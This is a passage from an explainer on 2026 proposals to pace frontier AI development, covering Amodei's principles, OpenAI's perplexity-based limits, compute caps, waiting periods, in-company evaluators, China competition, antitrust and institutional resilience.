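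Lifland supports the first three principles. He expects disputes over whether a model is dangerous enough to block, because the science of risk assessment is still weak. But he thinks a government veto is better than trusting companies to judge their own models.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, as Parekh notes in a follow-up post, though Trump could veto a bill. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try to slow AI at some point and warns that they will use a flawed method if nobody has worked out a better one by then. Amodei's principles partly address this, but they still need exact thresholds and penalties.

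### OpenAI's limits and the problem with perplexity

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may exceed human abilities. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Companies would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

One suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next words probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

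perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) for comparing developers by their models' perplexity. He published OpenAI's own scores, though this gave competitors a clearer view of its progress. Under his proposal, a developer would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gave two correct words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

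Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing his company's curve for pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity. He called loss an excellent research tool but warned that it has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Loss measures only the pretrained model, so a developer that reached its perplexity limit could keep improving its model through reinforcement learning without exceeding it.

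This gap has been large at OpenAI. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that the company's pretraining scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog, concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would have missed most of that progress.

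Companies are also difficult to compare because their models can divide the same text into different tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 240. If one divides the passage into 300 tokens, its loss per token is 0.8 and its perplexity is about 2.2. If the other uses 240 tokens, its loss per token is 1 and its perplexity is about 2.7. Scoring per character would remove this difference, but all companies would still have to use the same test passages and avoid training on them.

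Perplexity could still be useful as one of several warning signs. Pachocki wanted to combine it with other measurements, and it reflects improvements in pretraining that a count of chips would miss.

The proposal's omissions are a bigger problem than its measure. OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it, as Constantin noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, called OpenAI's post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh for a first proposal, but without someone to check the limits and a penalty for breaking them, the payoffs in the first table would stay the same.

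### Limiting research compute

A limit on releases controls when customers get a model, but the developer can still use it privately. If the model helps with research, the developer will finish the next one sooner. A long ban on releases could leave the public knowing less about the most capable models while development continued at nearly full speed.

A cap on research compute slows development itself. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips for capability research and a law cuts that to 20%. If research speed is proportional to compute, work that took one year takes three. If speed is proportional to the square root of compute, because people and ideas matter too, the same work takes about 21 months.

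A cap would also stop a company from taking chips from its safety team to finish a late training run that had already used its full allowance. The company could still use those chips to serve customers, so the cap wouldn't guarantee the safety team any compute, but it would remove one of the main ways that safety work ends up with only the leftover compute.

Lifland, like Westover, prefers such caps to rules that depend on judging individual models. Regulators would still have to decide what counts as capability research. They would also have to tighten the cap over time, since better methods let researchers do more with the same chips.

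Amodei's waiting period falls between a release limit and a compute cap, because it restricts what a company can do with a new model internally but not how many chips it uses. He has argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. But Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the waiting period would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

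Lifland himself estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so neither independently confirms the other. Lifland generously assumed that the wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. He likes the idea but wants a longer wait, which Amodei's proposal would allow a government agency to impose.

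### Development that outsiders can't see

Strict rules on releasing models would give companies a reason to keep their best models private for longer. Regulators would then need to know what happens inside the company. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for evaluators to work there for this reason, and compares the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

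METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early example of this access, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

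That is a legitimate reason, since publishing research secrets could speed up the race the assessment was meant to inform people about. METR also had the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. But readers have to trust much of the reasoning without seeing it. A government inspector with a legal duty of secrecy could see everything and compare several companies, although the public would then have to trust the inspector.

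Compute is easier to check than ideas because chips take up space and use a lot of electricity. But audits like those Dean and Larsen propose could miss a small but important project.

### Competition with China

A law that applies only to American companies would not bind Chinese developers. If they didn't slow down at all, a 126-day delay would use up about a third of a twelve-month American lead, the top of Amodei's range, or nearly 70% of a six-month lead.

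Amodei replies that the United States has room to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. He wants both stricter chip controls and talks on safety, and he welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Stricter controls could extend the US lead but could make China less willing to cooperate.

Lifland thinks the American lead is far too short for the many years of slower development he believes are necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume development, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing to China.

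An international deal would need the same shared measure, verification and penalties as a domestic law, but no court could impose the penalties. Each government would have to rely on threats such as restricting trade or resuming the race. Inspectors would also need access to data centres that each country considers important to its security. These are serious obstacles, but a purely domestic law can't deal with a foreign rival that cuts its tests.

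### Antitrust law and the leading companies

Competition law usually forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. If OpenAI and Anthropic privately agreed to delay their next models by six months, customers could reasonably suspect a cartel. Amodei acknowledged in September that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support.

A law avoids most of the antitrust problem because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals. Pachocki's proposal also reduces the problem, since each developer could adopt the limits individually. But developers that discuss limits in private and then publish matching ones might still attract a regulator's attention. A narrow antitrust exemption for safety agreements would help, provided it didn't cover prices or customers.

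Critics also worry that the companies ahead today will write rules that preserve their lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself, and especially to trusting Amodei with so much power. He points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing that race down.

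The design of a rule determines whom it helps. If outside evaluation costs $10 million a year, that is 0.03% of revenue for a company earning $30 billion and 10% for one earning $100 million. Exempting smaller developers, as California does for many of its duties, removes most of this disadvantage. Capping every company's research at the same percentage of its compute would preserve the lead of the company with the most chips, while setting the same absolute cap for all would narrow it. Amodei's waiting period could also help companies that are behind, if it applied only to models that advanced the frontier.

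Karpf's objection is strongest when companies write the thresholds themselves. The leaked bill somewhat supports this worry, since Anthropic's private draft gave the government much less power than the company's chief executive later called for in public.

### Preparing institutions for AI

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the models improve. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

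Secure software and good backups help protect a hospital from an AI-assisted attack whether the model came from California or China, and whether or not its developer obeyed a limit. They also help against models whose weights are already public and can't be recalled under any new limit. But hospitals, banks and governments change slowly, so they would benefit from a delay too.

The disagreement with Lifland is mainly about how fast and how far AI could improve once it does most of the research. If that research could soon produce systems people can't control, better backups wouldn't be enough. If organisations adopt AI slowly and can fix weaknesses as they appear, a few months' delay in the newest models matters less than how well people use the time.

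Resilience doesn't remove a developer's incentive to cut tests, though. It may even strengthen that incentive slightly, because the developer expects to pay for fewer accidents.
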